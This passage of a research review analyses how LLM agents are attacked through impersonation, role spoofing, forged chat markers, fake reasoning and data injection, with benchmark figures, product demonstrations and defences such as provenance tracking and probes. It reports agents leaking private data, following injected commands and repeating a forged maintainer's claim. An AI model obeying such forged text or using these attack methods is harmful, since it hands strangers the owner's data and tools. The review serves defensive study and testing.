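Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, measured impersonation over many runs. In their simulation, one agent shares private information with a second, the defender, and a third, the attacker, tries to get it from the defender through simulated email and other applications. A program uses the results of earlier runs to improve the attacker's instructions, then the defender's, then the attacker's again.

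The results below are for agents built on GPT-4.1-mini in five scenarios, with 20 runs of each. The score is 100% if the defender leaks everything in its first action, lower if it leaks later or leaks only part, and 0% if it leaks nothing.

| Attacker | Defender | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Basic privacy instructions | 3.4% |
| Claims that the person has consented, and that the matter is urgent | Basic privacy instructions | 76.0% |
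| Makes the same claims | Must get consent from the person directly | 2.5% |
| Poses as the person and sends the consent himself | Must get consent from the person directly | 42.2% |
| Poses as the person in the same way | Must also verify who sent each message | 7.1% |

The score also depends on speed, so it is not an attack success rate. But a run with no leak scores zero and no run can score more than 100%, so an average of 42.2% means at least 42.2% of runs leaked something.

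Impersonation became useful only after the defender started asking for consent. Against the basic instructions, the attacker could simply claim that the person had agreed. Once the defender required consent directly from the person, that claim scored 2.5% and impersonation scored 42.2%. The spoofing effect therefore depends on the defence as well as the model, and adding an identity rule can increase it even while overall leakage falls.

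The difference of about 40 points probably overstates the effect of the false identity, because the impersonation attack was also better adapted to the consent rule. The program had developed that attack against the rule, whereas it had developed the claims of consent against the weaker basic instructions. The figures also include no case in which the real person consented, so they can't show how much of that person's authority the impostor obtained.

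The effect was smaller with a different defending model and in new scenarios. When Zhang and Yang replaced the defending model with the larger GPT-4.1, impersonation scored 6.8% and claims of consent scored zero. They also adapted the attacks to 100 new scenarios, where claims of consent scored 6.5% against the consent rule. Impersonation scored 17.6% in those scenarios, rising to 32.4% when the program that adapted the attacks was given the most successful strategies to copy. For the five original scenarios, the researchers had chosen ones where a direct request leaked very little, so they were not typical. Across the 100 new scenarios, a direct request scored 31.2% against the basic instructions.

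In a test outside the simulation, GPT-5.1 operated a real Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser. The impersonation attack worked in three of five trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. In the simulation, the attacker sent the false consent from his own account, so the defender could see evidence that it was false. Zhang and Yang say such a message would never deceive a person.

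*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, reports much higher rates. It uses a team of four agents for each of five fields, such as law and healthcare. In its impersonation attack, the user's request falsely states that someone in authority has asked for a harmful action. The attack succeeds if an agent calls the corresponding tool. Each model faced 50 such cases, ten per field. When the agents handed work to one another freely, the average success rate over ten models was 82%. The rates for individual models ranged from 52% to 94%.

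The paper assumes that well-aligned agents would normally refuse these actions. But its main results compare impersonation with other attacks, not with the same requests made without false authority. It also reports that agents often complied with openly malicious instructions, so the true *p*<sub>0</sub> might be high.

Another attack, which adds a direct order to ignore the original task without claiming any identity, gives a rough idea of how much the claimed identity matters. When a lead agent directed the team, or the agents took fixed turns, both attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on average. When the agents handed work over freely, the order without a claimed identity averaged 68% and impersonation averaged 82%. The attacks differ in other ways, so this isn't a proper control, but it suggests that much of the 82% could have been achieved without impersonating an administrator.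 The models, which include GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also several generations old.

*ClawSafety* (2026) isolates the effect of identity more directly, using an attacker's email that appears to come from a colleague. In each of eight cases, the researchers planted five secret codes and counted how many appeared in the agent's output. When the simulated workplace had named colleagues, the agent leaked all 40 codes. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the attack otherwise unchanged, the agent leaked 19. They attribute the drop to the agent no longer being able to match the sender to a known colleague.

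This is good evidence that familiar names increase trust, although the 40 codes come from eight cases and so aren't 40 independent observations. It is weaker evidence that job titles make an agent safer overall. Removing the names could also stop an agent from recognising real colleagues, and so lower *p*<sub>2</sub> as well as *p*<sub>1</sub>. A developer would need to know how often real colleagues still got what they needed.

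### Impostors who contact customer service

Banks and shops face this problem because their agents deal with strangers who claim to be particular customers. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents as a bank's card-support representative. Simulated callers spoke to the agents, which could freeze, cancel or replace cards in a working database. Before an agent shared or changed anything, it had to obtain the last four digits of a card, the caller's name, and an address or phone number that matched the bank's records.

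Each agent faced each scenario three times, giving 33 calls per scenario. The agents resisted all 33 calls from a caller who tried to use a branch manager's authority, 32 from one who posed as a bank employee, and 29 from one who said that somebody had already verified him.

The impostors therefore failed in 94 of 99 calls. That is a much better result than those in *TAMAS*, but it comes from three scripts, and several of the agents share the same language model. Impostors can also fail because the agents are bad at helping anyone, and over the whole benchmark the agents handled only 63% of calls correctly. It would help to know how many of the 94 failures involved requests that the same agents could complete for a properly verified customer.

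Some agents correctly declined to change a card but told the unverified caller which of his answers was wrong, so he could correct his details one at a time in later calls. A judge who checked only whether the card had changed would record a failed attack, even though the agent had made the next attempt easier. Meyer and colleagues, whose employer runs the testing platform, argue for scoring refusal and confidentiality separately.

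*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of tasks in which a customer-support agent handles refunds for people who may not be who they claim to be. A program checks the refund log afterwards, and the agent fails if it paid anyone without verification, regardless of what it told the customer. The group also includes a genuine, verified customer as a control, so an agent can't do well on every task by refusing everyone.

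However, the benchmark's headline rates are averages over eight kinds of attack, not rates for impersonation alone. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of trials when the agent worked alone and in 41.1% when a simulated user took part. An attack counts as successful if the agent breaks any one of the task's rules, so an agent that refuses an unauthorised refund but reveals the customer's details can get the same mark as one that pays out. This scoring is a reasonable test of whether an agent behaved correctly, but anyone who wants to know what an impostor gained needs the separate results.

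### Checking identity outside the model

In all these tests, the model had some part in deciding who was speaking, based on the input it received. If a system receives only the text of a message, a real administrator and an impostor can send identical input. The model will then respond to both in the same way, apart from chance, so *p*<sub>1</sub> equals *p*<sub>2</sub> however capable the model is. It can refuse more impostors only by refusing more administrators as well.

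Discord gave Ash a more reliable identifier, an ID number that the impostor could not change. But the model had to check the number, and in the private channel it did not. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so that the agent could compare IDs in any channel. The researchers consider this a partial remedy because it works only on platforms that provide an ID users cannot change.

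In a stricter design, the application makes the decision instead of the model. It checks a password, a login session or a cryptographic signature, and enables only the tools that this person may use. Abbas and Xu recommend this, and add that nothing a user or model writes should be able to change the record of who is logged in. An impostor may still get the model to treat him as the owner, but the model can't use the owner's tools.

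When a working check protects an action, *p*<sub>1</sub> is zero for anyone without the owner's credentials, so a low rate in a spoofing test no longer measures how well the model recognises impostors. An attacker who steals the owner's password can expect *p*<sub>2</sub>, because the application will treat him as the owner. The useful question is then how easily he could steal the password.

Leong tested one such check, a separate program that rejects unsigned instructions and limits which files an agent can delete. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records, and the agent deleted no files outside its permitted area in 1,350 trials. Leong calls this a test of whether the software works correctly, not an estimate of how well it would withstand attackers who adapt. In a separate set of 473 attacks, one exposed a flaw, which Leong then repaired. A success rate of 0.2% would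 be misleading here, because the check follows fixed rules and an attacker who knew of the flaw could probably have used it every time.

Such a check does not stop every attack. In 31 of 42 trials, someone with valid but limited permission got Leong's agent to delete files that the permission covered. The software had identified the person correctly but could not judge whether the deletion was a good idea. *Aegis* (2026) studied voice agents in banking, IT support and logistics and found something similar. Limiting the agents to database queries was effective against identity fraud and data theft, but callers could still waste resources or talk an agent into exceeding its role.

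Verifying someone's identity can even increase harm if the model takes a verified identity as evidence that the person is right. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines systems in which several agents work together and see one another's displayed identities. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements. Certifying them as genuine increased the final harm in all the agent software tested, because the agents still saw the identities and had more reason to trust them.

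## Text that passes for the user or a trusted source

In role spoofing, text from a tool or document passes for a message from the user. A working login check doesn't prevent this. Suppose the email assistant's owner has logged in and asks for a summary of new mail, and a stranger's email contains text that the model mistakes for another message from the owner. The application has correctly identified the owner and enabled the owner's tools, so the model can use them to do what the stranger wants.

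### How a model tells who is speaking

A language model receives a conversation as a single stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. The stream includes the developer's instructions, the owner's requests, the model's earlier replies and every email it opens. To keep these apart, the surrounding software puts markers around each message and labels its source, such as "user" or "tool".

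An attacker might try to forge these markers, so developers reserve special tokens for them. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software should convert them into ordinary tokens, which look identical to a person but not to the model. The model can then follow a reliable rule, which is to find the most recent genuine marker and read the label next to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with only two layers could follow this rule.

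Training doesn't force a model to use the markers to identify who is speaking. In ordinary conversations, the markers and the style of the text point to the same speaker, so a model can do well by relying on either. Which one it relies on becomes apparent only when an attacker writes text whose style doesn't match its markers. Edelman and colleagues divide the unreliable cues into content, such as a short instruction that sounds like a user, and structure, which is anything that looks like the boundary between two messages.

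The style of an attack can greatly affect its success rate. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, imitated the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which a model normally treats as its own. Adding this forged reasoning raised six OpenAI models' compliance with a set of harmful requests from at most 4% to between 17% and more than 80%. When another model reworded the forgeries to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments had worked almost as well as plausible ones, so the style seems to have mattered more than the argument.

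Attacks also succeed more often when they imitate the target model's own conversation format. In *ChatInject* (2025), attacks that presented a made-up conversation in plain text succeeded 13.8% of the time on average, compared with 45.6% when the conversation was in the model's format.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much of this effect comes from the reserved tokens. They kept the characters of a forged message the same and changed only whether its markers reached the model as reserved or ordinary tokens. In one set of attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 98% with reserved tokens and 40% with ordinary ones. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 83% to 75%, because the visible text could still lead that model to treat the forged message as genuine. A tester who can only send text to a hosted service can't make this comparison,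 because the host decides how to convert the text into tokens.

Models also differ in which cues they follow. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether a particular phrase had come from a tool. Imitated structure fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitated structure did. The results depended on the question's wording, so they don't establish a fixed profile for each model.

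The order of messages can also affect which instructions a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions. When a policy at the start of the developer's message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most cases when they acted.

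### Comparing the injection with a real request

An attack may fail only because the model would refuse the same request from the real user, as with the reluctant assistant asked for the contract. Edelman and colleagues therefore tested the same requests both as attacks and as instructions from the real user, using office tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing prompt injection. Some of AgentDojo's attack tasks are obviously malicious, such as sending a security code to an outsider and then deleting the evidence.

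For each model, the researchers drew more than 100 random pairs, each with an ordinary task and an attacker's task. In the control condition, the user asked for the ordinary task and, once that was finished, for the attacker's task. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and a tool call result contained the attacker's request. The injected text imitated the style of a user and the format of a conversation. The last column below is the injection rate divided by the control rate.

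| Model | Injected | User asks (control) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

For Opus 5, the raw rate of 29.7% and the ratio of 103.6% describe the same result. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the model would carry out about 297 injected requests and 286 requests from the real user. The raw rate is 297 divided by 1,000, and the ratio is 297 divided by 286. Opus 5 failed to complete about 70% of the injected requests, but it failed about as often on the user's requests, so those failures are not evidence that it noticed the forgery.

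The two measures can rank models differently. Sonnet 5 looks more vulnerable than Opus 5 by the raw rate, because injected requests succeeded against it more often. But Sonnet 5 was also much more willing to do these tasks for the user, and its willingness fell by about a third when the requests were injected. By the ratio, it was better than Opus 5 at telling the two sources apart. An owner who wants to know how often these attacks would work needs the raw rate, while a developer trying to fix the confusion between speakers needs the ratio.

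A ratio above 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives an injection more authority than the user. The two rates for Opus 5 differ by only 1.1 percentage points. If the researchers had tried 100 independent pairs once in each condition, the margin of error for the difference would be about 13 points. Repeating the trials would narrow that margin, but Edelman and colleagues confirm that 100% is within the margin of error for Opus 5 and doubt that the model obeys injections more than it obeys users.

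The conditions also differed in more than the source of the request, because the injection imitated earlier replies and tool results, while in the control the model had really done the first task. This invented history might make a model more or less likely to continue, regardless of who it thinks is speaking. The ratio also includes no condition like the stranger in the three-condition design, so it can't show how much the imitation added to a plain injected request.

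Edelman and colleagues also found a weakness in AgentDojo's test software. For over 60% of the benchmark's task pairs, they could write attacks that succeeded before the agent had done anything. They left these attacks out because counting them would have raised the success rate without showing anything about the models.

### Tasks that anyone might request

AgentDojo's attack tasks are often suspicious in themselves, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to the request or to who made it. Edelman and colleagues built a second test that draws both the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control.

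In one task, the agent reads the latest email and either adds a meeting to the calendar or saves a note, depending on what the email says. Every task ends in a specific action that no other task in the same setting requires, so the testers can see whether the agent followed the user or the attacker. An agent that does nothing gets no credit for resisting the attack.

Without an attack, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time. With an injection, the attacker's task succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, 98.8% against Sonnet 5 and 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate was lower against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%. These raw rates need little adjustment because the models could nearly always do the tasks when the user asked.

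The exception did not hold across tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the highest ratios in AgentDojo, at 96.3%, while Opus 4.8 had the lowest there but failed every time in the second test. Opus 4.8's results may differ because it became suspicious of AgentDojo's more obviously malicious requests when they arrived in a tool result, and had no such warning in the second test. Neither test shows how well a model resists role spoofing in general.

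### What the tests assume about the injected text

In both tests, the attacker could put any text into a tool result, and no software filtered or escaped it (escaping rewrites characters that could pass for formatting so that they count as ordinary text). The attacker could imitate the reserved tokens but not use them. Edelman and colleagues argue that a model should be able to distinguish real reserved tokens from imitations, and they chose this permissive setup to test the model rather than the defences of a particular tool.

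The results therefore describe what a model does when the forged text reaches it unaltered. They don't show that every such email would take over a product built on Opus 5, because the product might remove the suspicious text, run a separate detector or ask the owner before it acts. A product with none of these protections might do as badly as the model did in the test.

The researchers reran the AgentDojo test on two models with a more restricted attacker. AgentDojo normally presents tool results in YAML, which escapes some characters. With YAML, the attack still reached a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4 but did not succeed on Opus 5. The researchers then switched to JSON and escaped line breaks and quotation marks. With this setup, the attack reached ratios of 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5.

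The 95% interval for Opus 5 in that rerun was 76% to 92%, so the real user had an advantage over the injection. The rerun also shows that two assistants with the same model can differ in vulnerability because their tools format data differently. Testers who report a role-spoofing rate should say which format they used.

### Forged senders and other false records

An attacker can also forge the source of information without posing as the user. Suppose the user asks the assistant to follow any instructions from Alice about tomorrow's meeting. The email tool gives each message's sender and body in separate fields, but the attacker controls the body and can write text there that looks like a second email, sent by Alice. If the assistant is fooled, it acts on the forged email while still doing the task the user requested.

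Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They contrast it with ordinary instruction injection, where the model treats outside text as a command. Escaping works less well than in conventional software because a model may accept an inexact imitation of the punctuation that separates fields.

The researchers added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and changed its tool results to JSON. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent built on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. The table gives the success rate of data injection with various defences added.

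| Added defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Detector that screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model that reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Rules that limit the agent's actions | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

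The detector flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request helped little because the actions usually fit the request. For instance, when a user asks for the maintainer's fix, applying a fix that appears to come from the maintainer looks correct.

Strict tracking labels data by its source and restricts how the agent can use it. It stopped all 108 attacks, although by the 3/*n* rule the true attack success rate could still be nearly 3% if the attacks were independent. But the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with strict tracking, down from 86.5%. With random codes on field names instead, it completed 83.3%, but the codes couldn't stop an attacker from adding a false item to a list that the agent was going to total.

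All these rates are for one model and for attackers who know the format of the agent's data. Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside the agent, asking them questions such as who had sent an email. Across 157 cases, the models gave the attacker's false information 31% to 43% of the time with JSON data and 33% to 100% of the time with web pages. This test measures whether a model misreads a record, not whether an agent would then do something harmful.

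### What happened in real products

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on products. When connected to a user's email and asked who had sent a message, ChatGPT and Claude both named the forged sender. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was connected to the workplace chat service Slack and attributed the sensitive content of an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator.

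These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but the researchers give no success rates. The 49.1% figure comes from a simulated agent with its own tools and settings, so it doesn't measure how often forged emails fool ChatGPT. In the email and Slack cases, the assistants accepted a false source, but there is no evidence that anyone gained access or suffered harm.

Other demonstrations did lead to actions. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each ran a command from a stranger's comment on the software site GitHub, after the user had asked for a fix recommended by the project's maintainer. The stranger's comment contained text made to look like a second comment, written by the maintainer. The agents generally rejected such commands when they came openly from an untrusted user, so the forged identity mattered. By default, all three asked the user for approval first,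 but in their explanations they repeated the false claim that the maintainer had recommended the command.

The attacker also needs to know the data format, which limits what these cases show. For the coding agents, the researchers could see how GitHub comments appeared in the tool's output. For email in ChatGPT and Claude, they had to extract the format with jailbreaks, which they note might not always work. A related attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gave page elements random identifiers that an attacker could not easily predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but that doesn't show whether their products are still vulnerable.

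### A tool that says it is the user

Some attacks impersonate the user without imitating the format of a conversation. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard introduced by Anthropic. In its "user impersonation" attack, the attacker controls a tool whose response claims in plain words to come from the user and gives the agent an urgent new task. A program then checks the agent's workspace to see whether the harmful action happened.

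The average success rate across ten models from 2024 and 2025 was 45.69%. That average is a poor guide to any particular model, because the rates ranged from 0.33% for GPT-5 to 91.80% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude 4 Sonnet at 46.89%.

Zhang and colleagues present user impersonation as more effective than delivering the same harmful instructions in a false error message, which succeeded 39.21% of the time on average. But impersonation did better on only six of the ten models. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the false error message succeeded 65.90% of the time, 19 points more than impersonation. The two messages also differ in wording, so the 6.5-point gap between the averages can't measure the effect of claiming to be the user.

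The attacker in this benchmark runs the tool and can choose its entire response. Someone who can only send an email to the assistant's owner has less control, so the 45.69% doesn't apply directly to that situation.

### Whether a defence against one form works on others

A developer can train a model to ignore text that merely sounds like a user. Edelman and colleagues tested whether this training also protects a model from imitated message boundaries. They fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, one on misleading content and the other on forged structure. The table shows how often each copy correctly identified the source of text in new attacks.

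| Attack | Original model | Trained on content | Trained on structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forgery of Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forgeries of other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training the model against imitated content left it completely vulnerable to imitations of its own format, and it got no better at resisting imitated content when trained against imitated format. The test measured whether the model could name the source of a phrase, not what an agent would do. But it shows how a defence can score perfectly against one form of spoofing without teaching the model to rely on genuine markers.

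A much smaller model trained from scratch offers a possible explanation. It first relied on content to identify the speaker. After training against misleading content, it relied more on structure but did not distinguish real markers from fake ones, so it resisted content attacks better and structural attacks worse. The original Qwen model already failed every structural test, so its results could not show the same increase in vulnerability.

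An overall success rate can hide this problem. Suppose a test contains 90 attacks that imitate content and 10 that imitate Qwen's own format. On the figures above, training against the content attacks would reduce the overall success rate from 100% to 10%, but an attacker who used only the format attacks would still succeed every time.

The same problem can occur among attacks that all imitate structure. Zhan and colleagues tested a defence that converts forged markers into ordinary tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence cut the attacker's best success rate from 98.0% to 52.8% when the attacker could choose among six alternative spellings fixed in advance. The rate rose again to 92.2% when the attacker searched through more than 100 alternatives and tested the best one on new cases. The usual software option for this defence also left some tool-related markers unprotected in 33 of the 67 distinct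 tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between forms of attack when they targeted agents through web pages. A fake user command succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Testing only the fake command would have made most of these agents look secure.

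Testers therefore need to report separate rates for each form of spoofing. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, lists forged user messages and counterfeit tool results as separate types, which makes such gaps easier to notice. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome the attacks in their study if developers train on them. To show that a model has learned to identify the real source rather than recognise those examples, testers would have to try forms of imitation that developers left out of training.

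## What outside testing misses and inside testing adds

When forged text gets the email assistant to act, an outside tester can count how often this happens but can't see why. The model may have mistaken the text for a message from the owner, or it may have correctly identified the text as a stranger's and followed it anyway. These faults need different fixes but can produce the same success rate. A tester with access to the model's weights can look for evidence of which fault occurred.

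### What each kind of access allows

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Outputs | Outputs and some internal details, such as source code | Weights and internal activity as well |
| Change | Inputs, and any settings the host offers | The same, but with better-aimed inputs | Weights and internal activity as well |
| Repeat | A test on whatever the host is running that day | The same, unless the tester can run a copy | Any test, on a saved copy of the model |

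A white-box tester can use gradients to search for attacks. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output, such as the opening words of a compliant answer. The tester can therefore roughly rank thousands of possible changes in one calculation, while a black-box attacker who changes a word learns only whether the new version worked.

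This works best on images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with a different one. Many attacks on language models therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on each candidate to see which ones help. GCG, the search for a string that makes Llama 2 comply, works this way. Casper and colleagues point out that such searches often find strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to try.

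The tester can also alter the model's internal activity directly, rather than through text. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes some faults easier to find. However, there may be no text that would produce the same activity, so the success rate of these attacks can overstate what an outsider could achieve.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) can bring out behaviour that doesn't normally appear. If a model refuses to explain something dangerous, an outside tester can't tell whether it has the knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a brief run produces the dangerous answer, the model probably had the knowledge already, whereas a long run might have taught it. The result matters most when attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, which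 they can do if the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, but not if they can only email the assistant.

### Measuring whose text the model takes it to be

The third use of the weights is to measure what happens inside the model during an attack. Ye and colleagues did this to find out how far the model treated their forged reasoning as its own.

The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at each token and estimates the role the model assigns to it: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning, or its final answer. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned to tell roles apart by their writing style or by the markers that label them. They instead trained it on 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model, putting every passage inside each role's markers in turn. Because the words were the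 same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers then tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The probe was trained only on markers but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents markers and style in much the same way.

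The main test used 626 attempts on the same model. Half contained forged reasoning in support of one of 313 harmful requests, and half contained the same argument reworded in a plainer style. On average, the probe gave the forgeries a 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the real reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. When the researchers grouped the attempts by this score, 9% succeeded in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. The probe can produce the score before the model starts its response, so the score predicts success.

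The rise from 9% to 90% overstates how well the score predicts success, because the 626 attempts mix two kinds of text. The forgeries tend to score high and succeed, while the reworded versions tend to score low and fail. The success rate would therefore rise with the score even if the score didn't predict which forgeries succeed or which reworded versions do.

Two other results help to answer this objection. Ye and colleagues reworded the forgeries in smaller ways, and the success rate fell roughly in step with the score:

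| Change to the forged reasoning | Probe score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Rewrite the clipped sentences in normal prose | 42% | 26% |

(The paper says that these figures are for gpt-oss-20b, but it also gives 61% as the average for six models and a rate above 80% for this one, so the starting point is uncertain.)

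The researchers also tested web pages containing a hidden command to steal a file of credentials. They presented the command in 212 ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe's score for the command being user text was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that each presentation claimed. They estimated that a 10-percentage-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

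These scores also help explain why attacks fail. An attack can fail because the model correctly identifies the source of the text or because it recognises a familiar trick. A low success rate is compatible with either explanation, but recognising a trick gives little protection against a new version of it. When reworded forgeries failed, the probe mostly classified the text as the user's, which is evidence that the model had identified its source.

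The probes don't prove that the confusion causes the compliance. Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed that the score and the success rate moved together. A stronger test would change only the internal activity and check whether the attack still worked.

The method also needs the weights, so the researchers could use it on only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They used just one of these, gpt-oss-20b, to test how well the scores predict attacks. Rewording the forgeries also made them much less effective against o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, which the researchers attacked from the outside. That result fits the same explanation but can't confirm it.

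A developer can put probes in its own closed models. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of using probes to flag injected instructions in Claude Opus 5. Edelman and colleagues' own detector raises an alarm when a probe indicates that the model has attributed part of a tool result to the user. They trained it on conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks, and it separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly.

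### Whether auditors need the inside

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on such access.

A black-box auditor can find failures but can't rule them out with any finite number of queries. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter. A developer who learns what the auditor tests can correct the model's answers in those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Even a developer who wants to fix it gets little help from a list of bad outputs, because the main way to use the list is to train the model further on the same examples.

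Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An outside auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery, but an auditor with inside access can check whether a classifier can detect the user's stated politics in the model's internal activity. If none can, the model is unlikely to be adapting to them. That would be stronger evidence than any number of neutral answers, provided the classifier could have found the information if it was there.

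Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggest letting auditors run programs on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on its premises, under legal duties like those of financial auditors.

Real attackers usually lack the weights, but Casper and colleagues argue that white-box tests still find more faults in a system that outsiders can reach only through its interface. Attackers can also run a gradient search on an open model and send the result to a closed one, which worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor who wants to find faults before attackers do has no reason to work with only the access that attackers have. But the email assistant's owner is worried about strangers who send emails, and a gradient search measures what a much better-equipped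 attacker could do, so its success rate should not be presented as the rate that a stranger would achieve.

A tester can also have a model's weights and know little about the product. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM ran on proprietary agents in 2025. One agent proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in it that the agent would read but that didn't show on the page. The agent's developers had tried to limit it to safe commands, but some of the permitted commands could start others. The testers took control of the machine the agent ran on and found that the machine could reach copies of other customers' code.

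The other product was a platform for building agents, where users could write their own tools. Its debugging page ran a user's code directly, without involving the language model, so examining the model's weights could not have revealed the flaw and safety training could not have fixed it.

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM had the GitHub agent's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They call this white-box access, but it is closer to grey-box. They say the information sped up the test but was not necessary, and that a determined attacker could have inferred much the same from outside.

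*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box audits apply to any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice. These advantages are compatible with the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient. Casper and colleagues also ask for details of how the developer deploys the model, so the objection about missing filters and tools applies to an audit of the weights alone, not to the full access they ask for.

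### When a white-box test finds less

A white-box test can also understate how vulnerable a model is. GCG used the weights of Llama 2 13B and succeeded 31% of the time, while Huang and colleagues reached 89% without gradients. They made more attempts, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that an attacker could do better than 31%.

A gradient search on text can fail because it reaches a string that no single replacement improves, even though a completely different string would work. It can also fail because it targets one particular opening, such as "Sure, here is", when the model would more readily comply using different words, or because it runs out of steps. Casper and colleagues concede that gradient methods are harder to use on text than on images, that some black-box methods are competitive on language models, and that people write some of the most effective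 attacks.

A low white-box attack success rate reflects only one kind of search. A model that resists gradient search is still vulnerable if people can break it by typing ordinary sentences. When testers have run both kinds of attack against the same system, the higher rate, with its margin of error, is the better guide to what a capable attacker could do.

### A filter tested with its source code but not its weights

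In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) asked expert attackers to get past a filter that protects AI agents. The filter is a small model that scans incoming text, deletes any instruction addressed to an AI and leaves the rest. The attackers had the source code but not the filter's weights, so this was a grey-box test.

The target was a simple email agent. Each attacker could put one email in its inbox, and the agent then received a fixed request to summarise messages about the bank UBS. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the summary to an outside address or sent a particular message to someone else. The attackers knew the agent's instructions and the contents of the inbox. They could turn off the filter to experiment, and could see exactly which parts of their email it had deleted.

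Das and colleagues publish only percentages, but all of them fit a total of 355 emails, which gives these counts:

| Filter | Success rate | Successful emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37% | 122 |
| Original | 2.82% | 10 |
| Retrained after the test | 1.69% | 6 |

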